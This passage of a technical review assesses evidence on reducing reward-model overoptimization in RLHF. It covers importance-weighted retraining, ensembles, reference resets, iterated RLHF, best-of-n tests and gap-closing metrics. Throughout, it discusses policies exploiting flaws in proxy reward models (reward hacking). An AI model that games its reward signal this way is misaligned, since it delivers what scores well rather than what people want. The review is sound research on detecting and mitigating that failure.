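Repeated resets approximate the plain average, which is the weakest of these defences. Coste and colleagues note that one reward model that greatly overrates a response can raise the average. During PPO against the average, disagreement among the five models rose almost threefold, which suggests that the policy was finding such responses. Ensembles of four or five members also beat those of three, the number in a corrected run with m = 3. Any benefit from averaging in the corrected runs is therefore likely to be modest, but only 4.2 points of the gain remain to be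 explained.

It is less clear how much two reward models have to differ for this to work. The proxies in a corrected run share their pretraining, so the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a small benefit. But *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three separate output layers reached about the same gold reward under PPO as an ensemble of three full models, and both reduced overoptimization. Small differences between reward models may therefore be enough for some of the benefit.

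If each retraining in the 2025 method starts from the SFT policy with a newly initialized final layer or a new data order, the retrained reward model is much like another member of Coste and colleagues' ensemble. By the calculation above, the method already contains a sequential version of an ensemble, although Ackermann and colleagues treat ensembles as a separate technique that others could combine with theirs.

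*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied a sequence of reward models more directly. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated new pairs of responses, a gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint. They then optimized a policy against the latest model's score, the average or lowest score across all models so far, or the score of a single model with averaged parameters.

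Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth round under every design, and for most designs the gains diminished after the third. Because every round added new labels, these runs can't isolate the effect of averaging either, but they are more informative about the policy's starting point. Restarting each round from the SFT policy was robust, while policies that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The corrected method always carries on from the previous policy, so a bad first reward model can do lasting damage.

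### Why unweighted retraining is the decisive run

The existing runs measure only the combined effect of retraining and the weights. Even if the 4.2-point difference held up over a hundred seeds, it could be due entirely to retraining, entirely to the weights, or to a large benefit from one and a small loss from the other. Only the missing run, with unweighted retraining, would distinguish these explanations.

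If the run finished near 71.7 percent on this seed, retraining and resets would explain the whole gain. If it finished near 67.5 percent, the weights would explain most of the remaining third, even though they are so close to one. The first result seems more likely because the weights change the loss so little.

One seed wouldn't be enough. If the chance difference between two runs from the same starting point has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, researchers would need about six seeds for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 4.2 points, and about 17 seeds for a difference half that size. At the run times Ackermann and colleagues report, retraining with and without weights on six seeds with m = 3 would take about four and a half days on one machine with eight A100 GPUs, not counting supervised fine-tuning and labelling.

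## Repeating the comparison under other conditions

Most of Ackermann and colleagues' additional experiments change one setting of the full method and compare the result with standard PPO. Nearly all use Pythia 1B on summarization with one random seed, and none includes a reward model retrained without importance weights. The experiments can therefore show whether the full method still works under other conditions, but not which part of it produces the gain.

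Using one seed also makes small gains hard to distinguish from random variation. With the same model, task and settings, standard PPO reached a gold win rate of 59.6 percent in the ablation, 62.9 percent on average in the main comparison and 64.4 percent in the exponent sweep. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of roughly 3 points, so a gain should exceed about 6 points before it counts as evidence.

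### Fewer and more labelled pairs

Importance weighting increases variance, which does the most harm when there are few labelled pairs. Ackermann and colleagues therefore repeated the summarization experiment with smaller datasets. The corrected method got gradually worse as the number of pairs fell, but it stayed ahead of PPO. When pairs were scarce, DPO and WPO did better than the methods that generate new responses, but they did worse when pairs were plentiful.

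This doesn't show that importance weighting tolerates small datasets, because the flattened weights add almost no variance under the spread of log-weights assumed earlier. They reduce the effective sample size by about 0.01 percent, whatever the size of the dataset. Testing the variance problem would require a larger flattening exponent.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) instead labelled more pairs, up to 20 per prompt. They trained policies with GRPO against an ordinary reward model, on the same summarization task and with the same gold model. The table shows the final gold win rates.

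| Labelled pairs | Pythia 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| About 116,000 | 21.0% | 66.9% |
| About 580,000 | 63.3% | 94.5% |
| About 1.2 million | 55.3% | 94.3% |
| About 2.3 million | 64.1% | 95.3% |

All these pairs came from the SFT policy, and off-policy correction is meant to address the error that more such pairs cannot remove. For Qwen, five times as many pairs raised the win rate by 27.6 points, so most of the error with 116,000 pairs was the kind that more data removes. The final 94.5 percent is also higher than the 89.6 percent that the corrected method reached with 278,496 pairs, though the two experiments differ in algorithm and other settings. Pythia 1B stopped improving after the first increase, possibly because the reward model was too small to fit the gold model, but Ono and colleagues also saw overfitting above a million pairs.

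The results suggest that DPO does well with little data because its performance declines less after peaking than GRPO's does. With 116,000 pairs, GRPO peaked at 55.8 percent and finished at 21.0 percent, while DPO peaked at 52.3 percent and finished at 49.2 percent.

### Shorter stages and more of them

Ackermann and colleagues found that stages of 100,000 samples gave a higher final gold score than stages of 50,000 or 25,000, and a higher score at the same KL divergence. Stages of 10,000 did much worse. If the weights were responsible for the gain, shorter stages ought to help, because in theory the reward model should be retrained after every policy update. Short stages had an advantage only early in training, which could matter to someone who can run only a few policy updates.

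They attribute this to the value network, which needs about 20,000 samples to recover from each reset, so the policy would never train with an accurate value network if stages lasted only 10,000 samples. The 2026 follow-up suggests another reason, which also applies to GRPO. In it, Ackermann and colleagues saw the reward model's accuracy recover only after the proxy reward had levelled off, and a short stage ends before that happens.

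Short stages also move the KL reference more often. A run of 300,000 samples can be split into 3 stages of 100,000 or 30 stages of 10,000. If every stage converged, 30 stages at β = 0.05 would be equivalent to a single stage at β of about 0.0017. Such short stages won't converge, so the penalty weakens by less than this. An experiment could separate these explanations by retraining the reward model every 25,000 samples while moving the reference and resetting the value network only every 100,000.

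Shorter stages would also make the run longer. With three stages, two retrainings of 52 minutes each make the corrected run 19 percent longer than standard PPO (653 minutes against 549). Stages of 25,000 samples would require 11 retrainings, which would take 572 minutes, more than all the PPO training in the run.

On the seed used for the ablation, adding full-length stages raised the gold win rate from 68.6 percent with two stages to 71.7 with three, 74.4 with four and 74.9 with five. The last increase is too small to distinguish from no change, and Ackermann and colleagues also read it as a sign of saturation. The five-stage run used 500,000 samples, compared with the usual 300,000 for standard PPO. More PPO training might not have closed much of the gap, since PPO's gold score had already stalled.

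The resets could explain this pattern at least as well as the weights could. Each stage moves the reference again, and at convergence five stages have the same optimum as one stage with a fifth of the penalty. Retraining may also help, because the first reward model's share of the average falls from a third with three stages to a fifth with five.

### A language model as labeller and judge

Ackermann and colleagues also replaced the gold reward model with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, which they used to pick the summary in each pair that better captured the post's content. The SFT policy's win rate was 30.1 percent, and standard PPO raised it to 57.0 percent. The corrected method reached 62.9 percent with two stages and 70.4 percent with three. The two-stage gain of 5.9 points over standard PPO is borderline for a single seed, but the three-stage gain of 13.4 points is well above what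 chance would explain.

GPT-4.1 nano slightly favoured whichever summary came first. For evaluation, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as ties. They don't mention doing this for the training labels, so some of those may reflect the order of the summaries rather than their quality. If so, this is the closest the 2025 experiments come to a test with noisy labels, and the gain was still present. But the same model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement would hold with a different judge.

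The full method also made the outputs slightly less varied. Ackermann and colleagues generated 20 responses to each of 256 AlpacaFarm prompts with their trained Qwen policies and grouped the responses that meant the same thing. Standard PPO produced 11.90 distinct meanings per prompt, compared with 11.72 for the corrected method with two stages and 11.31 with three. The 5 percent drop with three stages is small, and they give no measure of uncertainty. Policies further from their starting point usually produce less varied outputs, so the moving reference could explain the drop.

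### A rerun by an overlapping team

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the 2025 experiments. The closest work is by Ono and colleagues, a team of five that includes the 2025 paper's three authors. They added the correction to GRPO for Pythia 1B on summarization and retrained the reward model every 100,000 samples. They also tested the correction together with their own method, SignCert-PO. During the policy update, SignCert-PO gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model could move the response's score from above average to below average, or the reverse.

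| Method | Final gold win rate | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.0 ± 5.4% | 55.8 ± 2.0% |
| GRPO with correction | 57.6% | Not reported |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0% | 62.1 ± 0.7% |
| SignCert-PO with correction | 62.3% | Not reported |

The correction raised GRPO's final win rate by 36.6 points, by far the largest gain in any of these experiments. Almost all of that gain comes from the collapse of uncorrected GRPO, since the gain over its best point during training is only 1.8 points. A developer without a gold model couldn't have found that point, so preventing the collapse is still a benefit. Standard PPO stalled but didn't collapse in the 2025 language-model experiments, so they don't cover this case.

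The size of the gain is still weak evidence of how much the correction itself helps. GRPO ran for 2,000 steps, or at least 512,000 responses, while the corrected run stopped at 300,000, so the baseline had more time to collapse. The baseline's KL penalty was also weak. Ono and colleagues chose β = 0.01 from a search that included 0.01 and 0.1 but no value in between. The 2026 follow-up searched between 0.03 and 0.08 for the same model and reached 62.2 percent with ordinary GRPO, though with more than twice as many labelled pairs.

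It is also unclear what they ran. They describe the correction as retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses, but the 2025 method reweights old pairs and needs no new responses. If the description is literal, the rerun tested the effect of fresh data rather than importance weights. The wording may just be loose, because elsewhere in the paper they describe the method as importance weighting.

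The correction added 2.3 points when SignCert-PO was already preventing the collapse, which is too small a gain to count as an effect from a single run. Ono and colleagues also measured policy-sample accuracy during training, and it averaged 52.9 percent for GRPO with Pythia 1B, barely better than guessing. They don't report this accuracy for the corrected runs, where it would have been most useful.

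### Conditions that remain untested

**Noisy labels.** Deliberately adding label noise would probably shrink the gain. A strongly weighted reward model depends on fewer pairs, so each wrong label does more damage. The 2025 weights are close enough to one to avoid this problem, but a less accurate reward model still has more errors for the policy to exploit, and moving the KL reference gives the policy more room to reach them. In the follow-up's chatbot experiments, gradient regularization clearly beat reference resets when the reward model was weak, and resets were slightly ahead only with the most accurate reward model.

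Judging the policies with a model other than the one that labelled the pairs would probably shrink the gain from off-policy correction too, because some of what a policy learns is specific to the labelling model. Ono and colleagues tested their own method and several baselines this way, but not the corrected runs. AdvPO, a method that penalizes uncertain rewards, led GRPO by 26.0 points when scored by the gold model that had supplied the labels, and by 11.8 points when scored by Gemma-3-27B-it, an unrelated model from Google. The ranking of the methods stayed the same. Changing the evaluator doesn't always shrink the lead, however. SignCert-PO's lead over GRPO fell from 39.0 to 30.4 points under Gemma but rose to 49.9 under GPT-4.1 nano.

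Human judges' choices are noisier than a gold model's, which would reduce the gain from importance weighting. They are probably also harder for a small reward model to represent, and importance weights help when the model fits poorly. Stronger weights might therefore help more with human labels than with synthetic ones. With the 2025 weights, the noise would probably have the larger effect.

**Long responses.** Longer responses require a weaker correction to keep the same effective sample size. If the ratios of individual tokens vary independently, responses 100 times as long have log-weights spread 10 times as widely, so the flattening exponent must be a tenth as large.

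**Larger models.** Reward models above 6.9 billion parameters would probably have less error to correct. Ono and colleagues found that a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model lost accuracy more slowly during training than a 1-billion-parameter one. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimization for DPO and two related methods at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and did not test larger models because of limited computing power. The need for correction depends on how large the reward model is relative to the judge it imitates, so a large policy trained with a small reward model could still benefit.

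**Pairs from several or unknown policies.** If the labelled responses come from several known policies, the weight's denominator can be the average probability those policies assign to the response. The responses then cover a wider range and the weights become less extreme, but the wider range also helps an uncorrected reward model, so the gain over standard training would probably be smaller. If nobody knows which models wrote the responses, the method can't be used as it stands, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. The weights would have to be estimated, and errors in the estimates would reduce the gain further.

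### Importance weights in advertising and direct alignment

Advertising systems have this problem of unknown probabilities. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) worked with systems at Meta in which several stages decide which ad a user sees, and nobody records how likely each ad was to appear. They trained a classifier to tell which policy had chosen an ad for a user. If it gives a logged choice a 40 percent chance of coming from a new policy and a 10 percent chance of coming from the old one, the weight is 4. This approach could work for language models, given enough responses from each source.

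They used the weights to train a reward model that predicts clicks, then used its predictions to choose the best of several new policies. They compared three ways of training the reward model across 350 trials in a simulator where the true value of every policy is known. The table shows how often each method picked the best policy.

| Effective sample size of the weights | No weights | Weighted towards all new policies together | Separate model weighted towards each policy |
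|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 67% | 81% | 75% |
| 40 to 70% | 87% | 91% | 83% |
| 70% or more | 96% | 98% | 90% |

Here the weighted and unweighted reward models start from the same data, a comparison missing from the language-model experiments. The weights helped most where the old and new policies differed most. But training a separate model for each policy, which most resembles correcting towards the current policy in RLHF, helped only in that case and did harm elsewhere.

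The size of the weights also mattered. When Malmir and colleagues capped them at 1, so that no example could count for more than usual, the result at low overlap was close to that of the unweighted model. Caps of 10, 20 and 100 all gave about the same improvement. The 2025 language-model weights cannot exceed 1.002, which is close to the cap of 1.

The evidence from real traffic is much weaker. The weighted model picked the best of five candidate policies in 20 of 50 random subsamples, and the unweighted model did so in 18. The top two candidates were nearly tied. Both experiments are also easier than RLHF in one important way, because the policies are fixed and never learn to exploit the reward model.

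A small simulation in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) isolates the effect of the weights even more strictly. Every method used the same data and training runs, and the weights only influenced which trained model to select. Weighting reduced prediction error for two of three target policies and made no clear difference for the third. This suggests that, for language models, importance weights could be used with little extra compute to choose among several saved reward models by their weighted loss on held-out pairs.

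*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) puts importance weights directly into DPO to handle prompts, responses or preferences that differ between training and deployment, and reports that they helped in several such scenarios. That shift comes from the users rather than from the policy's own training.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) addressed the shift caused by training. They multiplied each pair's DPO loss by the ratio that defines the importance weight in off-policy correction, capped at a maximum value. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries labelled by a gold model. With a weak KL penalty, most of the other methods peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined, while weighted DPO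 kept improving or levelled off. The best cap was a log-weight of 1 (a maximum weight of about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural), with a win rate of about 92 percent. On a dialogue dataset judged by GPT-4, weighted DPO won 74.0 percent of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 71.1 percent, averaged over three seeds.

These weights are much stronger than those of the 2025 reward models, and they clearly changed the outcome. But Nguyen and colleagues suggest that they did so mainly by slowing training, rather than by targeting it better. As training goes on, the policy gives the labelled responses lower and lower probabilities, which shrinks the weights and therefore the updates. Training nearly stops at a KL divergence of about 30 nats, before the decline begins. Running ordinary DPO with a learning rate that falls at the same pace would show how much of the benefit comes from stopping early.

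## Testing with best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection tests a reward model without training a policy. A fixed policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response becomes the output. *RewardBench 2* (2025) therefore describes the method as extra computation at the time of use, not as training. No value network, KL reference or optimizer has to be reset, and the weights cannot slow down policy updates, as they seem to have done in Nguyen and colleagues' weighted DPO. If two reward models select from the same candidates, the gold rewards of their chosen responses can differ only because the models rank those candidates differently.

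The comparison therefore doesn't need the resets-only arm. It still needs unweighted retraining, because a new random seed also changes which responses a reward model selects. Repeating the comparison takes little compute. At the 2025 study's speed, training ten reward models with weights and ten without would take 14 hours on eight A100 GPUs, not counting the time to compute the weights.

### How far selection moves the policy

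Suppose the SFT policy generates the candidates. A response's proxy quantile, q, is the share of the SFT policy's responses to that prompt that the proxy scores lower. Best-of-n selects a response if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which happens with probability q^(n−1). Since the response could be any of the n candidates, best-of-n produces it n × q^(n−1) times as often as the SFT policy does.

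The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning responses. The average of log q for a winner is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. (The formula assumes that scores never tie. If a policy always wrote the same summary, the divergence would be zero for any n.)

PPO reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, about 60 nats in the training curves of Ackermann and colleagues. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion candidates per prompt to reach even 25 nats. But KL divergence exaggerates how much more PPO optimizes. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead,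 the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak. Proxy reward is therefore better than KL divergence for matching a value of n to a point in a PPO run.

Gao and colleagues also fitted a curve to each method in 2022. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, the curves are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

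reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

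The best-of-n curve suggests that lowering β would raise gold reward most at high n, which is also where importance weights have too little data. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. A corrected reward model that lowered β to 0.15 and left α unchanged would raise gold reward by 0.05 times the KL divergence. That is 0.09 at n = 16 and 0.30 at n = 1,000, in units of the gold score's standard deviation.

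### How many pairs the weights leave

The ratio n × q^(n−1) is also a response's importance weight for a best-of-n target, and it can't exceed n. For a pair in which both responses should look like best-of-n winners, the weight is

weight = n² × (q₁ × q₂)^(n−1)

which can't exceed n². This limit makes it possible to use the weights as they are, without flattening them almost to one.

Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1) for one response and n⁴/(2n − 1)² for a pair. The average weight is one, so the effective sample size is the number of labelled pairs multiplied by (2n − 1)²/n⁴. The table gives effective sample sizes for the 278,496 pairs in the 2025 study.

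| n | KL divergence | Largest pair weight | Effective sample size | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 1 | 278,496 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 4 | 156,700 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 16 | 53,300 | 19% |
| 8 | 1.20 nats | 64 | 15,300 | 5.5% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 256 | 4,100 | 1.5% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 4,096 | 270 | 0.1% |

At n = 16, the 1 percent of pairs in which both responses are in the proxy's top tenth account for 66 percent of the total weight. The concentration would be worse if the log-weights followed a normal distribution, as assumed earlier for PPO, because the same 1.84 nats per response would leave only about 180 effective pairs.

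The number of pairs a reward model needs limits how far a correction can reach. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over a small dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while four times as much data gave a much better score. If effective pairs are worth as much as ordinary ones, the effective sample falls to 2,000 at about n = 23, or 2.2 nats.

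More recent evidence is less pessimistic. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gain in gold reward under best-of-n grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, with no sign of a threshold at 2,000. (A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0 percent.)

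By that rule, cutting 278,496 pairs to 53,300 would reduce the peak gain by about 7 percent, and cutting them to 4,100 would reduce it by about 19 percent. These figures are rough, because Aouad and colleagues varied the number of training prompts, with 300 pairs for each, and did not weight any pairs. They still give an idea of how much a correction for n = 16 would have to gain from better targeting to outweigh the loss from the smaller sample.

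A milder target gives a much larger effective sample size. Best-of-n selection mostly requires distinguishing an excellent response from ordinary ones, so the target could be a pair with one best-of-n winner and one ordinary response. The weight is then the average of the two single-response weights. The effective sample size is about 60,200 pairs at n = 16 and doesn't fall to 2,000 until n is about 550. This differs from the correction that Ackermann and colleagues proposed, which assumes that both responses come from the current policy, but it suits picking one response from a mixed pool.

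### Running the comparison

Computing the weights requires each labelled response's quantile, and a few labelled pairs per prompt aren't enough to estimate it precisely. Sampling 64 more responses for each of about 116,000 summarization prompts would produce 7.4 million responses, roughly 25 times as many as a full PPO run generates. These responses would need only proxy scores, but the test would then take a lot of compute.

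The dataset of Aouad and colleagues avoids this cost. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and divided them into 300 pairs, so a response's rank among the 600 gives its quantile. With a dataset like that, the test has five steps:

1. Train the original proxy on the labelled pairs and compute every response's quantile from its scores.
2. Retrain several reward models with weights for a chosen n and several without, matching the starting parameters and the order of the pairs.
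3. Sample a large pool of responses to held-out prompts from the SFT policy, at the temperature used for the labelled pairs, and score the whole pool once with the gold model.
4. Let every reward model score the same pool, and record the gold score of the responses it would select at each n.
5. Plot the average gold score against n, with the proxy score beside it.

KL divergence depends only on n in best-of-n selection, so reward models compared at the same n are also compared at equal divergence. Comparing PPO curves requires choosing between equal samples and equal divergence.

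Step 4 doesn't require drawing n candidates over and over. Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used an estimator that averages over every possible subset of the pool. If a pool holds N responses and g(i) is the gold score of the response with the i-th lowest proxy score, the expected gold score of best-of-n is the sum of

g(i) × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

over all i from n to N, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a pool of four with n = 2, the proxy's favourite counts for 1/2, the second for 1/3 and the third for 1/6. Aouad and colleagues used 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, which makes the estimate for each prompt very precise. The uncertainty then comes mainly from the small number of prompts and from the reward models' random seeds.

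Selecting directly from the SFT policy's responses puts a fully corrected reward model at a disadvantage. At n = 16, a response at the median has a weight of 0.0005, so the retrained model learns almost nothing about the mediocre responses it has to reject. It might overrate a poor response that the original proxy ranked correctly.

Selecting in two rounds solves this problem and is closer to the staged PPO method. In the first round, the original proxy picks the best response from each group of 16. A pool of 8,192 responses per prompt yields 512 winners, all sampled from the best-of-16 policy for which the weights were computed. In the second round, each retrained model selects among those winners. The original proxy is a natural baseline, because using it again to pick the best of 16 winners is the same as using it to pick the best of 256 responses in one round. The winners can also be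 used as the current policy's responses in the two-by-two accuracy test.

Aouad and colleagues used the same pool to imitate PPO's KL penalty. They gave each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled proxy score, which approximates the best policy under this penalty. They found the same dependence on M as with best-of-n. The KL divergence in this approximation can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats, at which point one response has all the probability.

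A negative result in this test would be stronger evidence against the weights than a positive result would be for them. The pool contains the kind of responses that the labelled pairs cover, and the weights are still usable there. PPO can produce responses unlike anything in the pool, so weights that help in this test might still fail under PPO.

### Published results with other kinds of weights

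No published study appears to have compared corrected and uncorrected reward models under best-of-n selection. Ackermann and colleagues report no best-of-n results in their 2025 paper.

The closest model for the procedure is a best-of-8 test in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which studies how to choose pairs to label. The test used 1,000 held-out prompts, with the same candidate responses for every method, random seed and labelling budget. The proposed method did better than all five alternatives at all three budgets under each of two separate reward models. It chose pairs and did not weight them, so the result is evidence that best-of-n can detect differences in training data, but not that importance weights help.

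Several other methods weight or filter pairs for reasons unrelated to a change of policy. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to give informative examples more weight and mislabelled ones less. Its starting weight is exp(u − γq), where u is the variance of the reward model's predictions when parts of the network are randomly switched off, q here is the disagreement between prediction and label, and γ sets the balance. *DORM* then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a validation set. Its 12-billion-parameter reward model scored 90.5 percent on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 86.4 percent for a standard reward model, but it also learned from ratings of twelve separate qualities, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. Policies trained with this reward model won 61.2 percent of comparisons against policies trained with a baseline reward model.

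Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, kept only pairs whose two responses differ clearly in reward, and reported better reward models and policies. Best-of-n weights instead tend to favour pairs in which both responses score near the top, where the differences are often small. These may be the relevant pairs but still be poor training data, especially when the labels are noisy.

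Researchers can also change the preference pairs. A common way to build preference data is to sample N responses and pair the best with a random one or with the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses what reward function the Bradley–Terry loss recovers from such pairs. This sampling method supplies more high-scoring responses without large importance weights, but it requires new data. It also selects responses by quality, whereas importance weights don't depend on which response won.

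The clearest evidence that weights can change a reward model comes from Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They computed how a small change in each pair's weight would affect the trained model's loss on a target dataset, then adjusted the weights to lower that loss. They trained on 155,577 general chatbot comparisons and used science, mathematics and coding questions as the target. The weights lowered the loss on held-out target pairs from 0.6631 to 0.5572. The weighted and unweighted models used the same training pairs and matched random seeds, but only the weighted model benefited from the target labels.

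That advantage doesn't fully explain the results. When Driss and colleagues set aside 250 target pairs for learning the weights and added the rest to the training data, they got a lower loss than by training directly on all the target pairs. Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters. But on another target dataset, some of the weights overfitted.

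The same technique could learn weights for a changed policy from a few hundred gold-labelled pairs of best-of-16 winners. This would use new labels, so any gain would not be due to reweighting alone. But the learned weights could be compared with the formula. If they rose with the two responses' quantiles, that would support the importance weights without relying on the theory behind them.

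## Estimating how much of the gap is closed

Weighted retraining could beat unweighted retraining and still recover very little of the gold reward that a policy loses to an imperfect reward model. Measuring the share it recovers takes one more result, the gold reward of the same policy trained with an ideal reward model. The fraction closed is then

fraction closed = (G_weighted − G_unweighted) / (G_ideal − G_unweighted)

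where each G is the average gold score of a finished policy. At 0 the weights gained nothing, and at 1 they did as well as the ideal. Shifting or stretching the gold model's scores doesn't change the fraction, because it is a ratio of two differences.

All three policies need the same starting point, number of samples and schedule of reference resets. Ackermann and colleagues found in their 2026 follow-up that resets raise gold reward even with an unchanged reward model, so a baseline without resets would add the effect of the resets to the numerator.

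### Two ceilings

One candidate for the ideal is a reward model retrained on fresh gold labels, the last arm of the five-arm design. Using it as the ceiling shows how much of the benefit of new labels the weights provide without any new labeling. The weights are also meant to approximate this result, but even exact weights would usually fall short of it because weighting reduces the effective number of pairs.

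The other candidate ceiling is a policy trained directly on the gold model. Raychev and colleagues similarly define the ideal update for their judge-trained policies by replacing the proxy with the gold judge. The gap to this ceiling includes everything the policy loses by learning from a proxy, even the loss due to the proxy's small size, which no choice of training pairs can recover. The fraction of the gap closed will therefore normally be lower against this ceiling than against fresh labels.

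Training on the gold model requires a separate search for β, because the gold model's scores have a different spread from the proxy's. The run also has to be long enough, because Razin and colleagues found that a policy can at first gain more gold reward by training on a proxy than on the gold model itself. A PPO run of 300,000 samples would need 300,000 gold scores, fewer than the 556,992 used to label the 278,496 pairs in the 2025 study.

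### A worked example

These invented scores show how much the answer depends on the ceiling and the baseline:

| Run | Average gold score |
|---|---|
| Standard training | −8.5 |
| Unweighted retraining, with resets | −7.5 |
| Weighted retraining, with resets | −7.2 |
| Retraining on fresh gold labels, with resets | −6.5 |
| Training on the gold model, with resets | −4.5 |

The weights gain 0.3 points. Fresh labels gain 1.0 point, so the weights close 30 percent of that gap. Training on the gold model gains 3.0 points, so the weights close 10 percent of that larger gap. Measured against standard training, the same runs would give 65 percent (1.3/2.0) and 33 percent (1.3/4.0), but most of the 1.3-point gain would come from the resets and the retraining.

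The fraction is also noisy. If each average has a standard error of 0.1, the 95 percent interval around the 30 percent estimate is about 5 to 55 percent. Reaching that standard error would take about five seeds per run, judging by the exponent sweep, where the four gold scores have a standard deviation of 0.23. If fresh labels gained only 0.1 points instead of 1.0, the fraction would be a meaningless 300 percent, and it would be better to report the differences alone.

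### Why a win rate is no substitute

The fraction of the gap closed cannot be computed for the 2025 study because it reports neither ceiling. Ackermann and colleagues did not train a policy on the gold model, and they did not collect new human labels because they considered this too slow and costly. They also never retrained the reward model without importance weights, so the numerator of the fraction is missing too.

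A gold win rate of 100 percent is a poor ceiling for estimating how much of the gap is closed. It means only that the policy beats the reference summary on every post. A 1-billion-parameter policy might never manage that, even when trained on the gold model. A stronger policy might reach 100 percent and still have much more gold reward to gain, because the win rate doesn't measure the size of each win. For Pythia 1B on summarization, correction raised the win rate from 62.9 to 73.6 percent, which would close 10.7 of 37.1 points, or 29 percent, if 100 percent were the ceiling.

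Equal gains in gold score also produce unequal gains in win rate. Suppose the gold-score margins between the policy's summaries and the references follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points, which roughly fits the 2025 ablation. One extra point of gold score then raises a 60 percent win rate to 69 percent, but a 90 percent win rate to only 94 percent. In the ablation, resetting the value network and optimizer produced 16 percent of the full method's gain in gold score but only 3 percent of its gain in win rate.

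Resets alone took the same model to a 78.1 percent win rate in the 2026 follow-up, so a well-trained gold policy should reach at least that. If the ceiling is between 78.1 and 100 percent, the full method closed between 29 and 70 percent of the gap in win rate. These bounds are very loose. They assume that PPO could match what GRPO achieved in the follow-up, and they do not show how much of the gain came from the weights.

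### What fresh labels achieve elsewhere

The closest published match to the fresh-labels arm is the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, which used a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions per round. One design trained each new reward model only on the latest round's pairs, so the amount of data stayed constant and only its source changed, while another pooled the pairs from every round. Both restarted the policy from the SFT policy each round.

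Past about 200 nats, policies from the first round collapsed to negative gold scores. In the fourth round, both designs kept the gold score positive at the same distance, so fresh labels helped even when the total number of labels stayed the same. Pooling did even better, mainly between 50 and 200 nats, but by the fourth round it had four times as many labels. More data alone would help a lot, because 1,000 pairs is below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found.

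These results can't be applied to the 2025 study. Wolf and colleagues used less than 1 percent as many pairs per round and a KL penalty of 0.0001, 500 times weaker than 0.05. Their uncorrected policies could degrade much further, which makes the benefit of fresh labels look large. They also didn't train a policy on the gold model or test importance weights.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling each to the same mean and variance. Training on only the latest pairs kept the two distributions close in the final round. Close distributions are weaker evidence than policy-sample accuracy, because two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores but rank the responses quite differently.

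Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared offline and periodic training with the same total number of labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated human choices with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the offline version, the SFT policy generated every labelled pair. In the periodic version, the newest policy began generating the pairs after every 25,600 labels, and both the reward model and the policy then restarted from their initial parameters. The periodic version reached clearly higher win rates.

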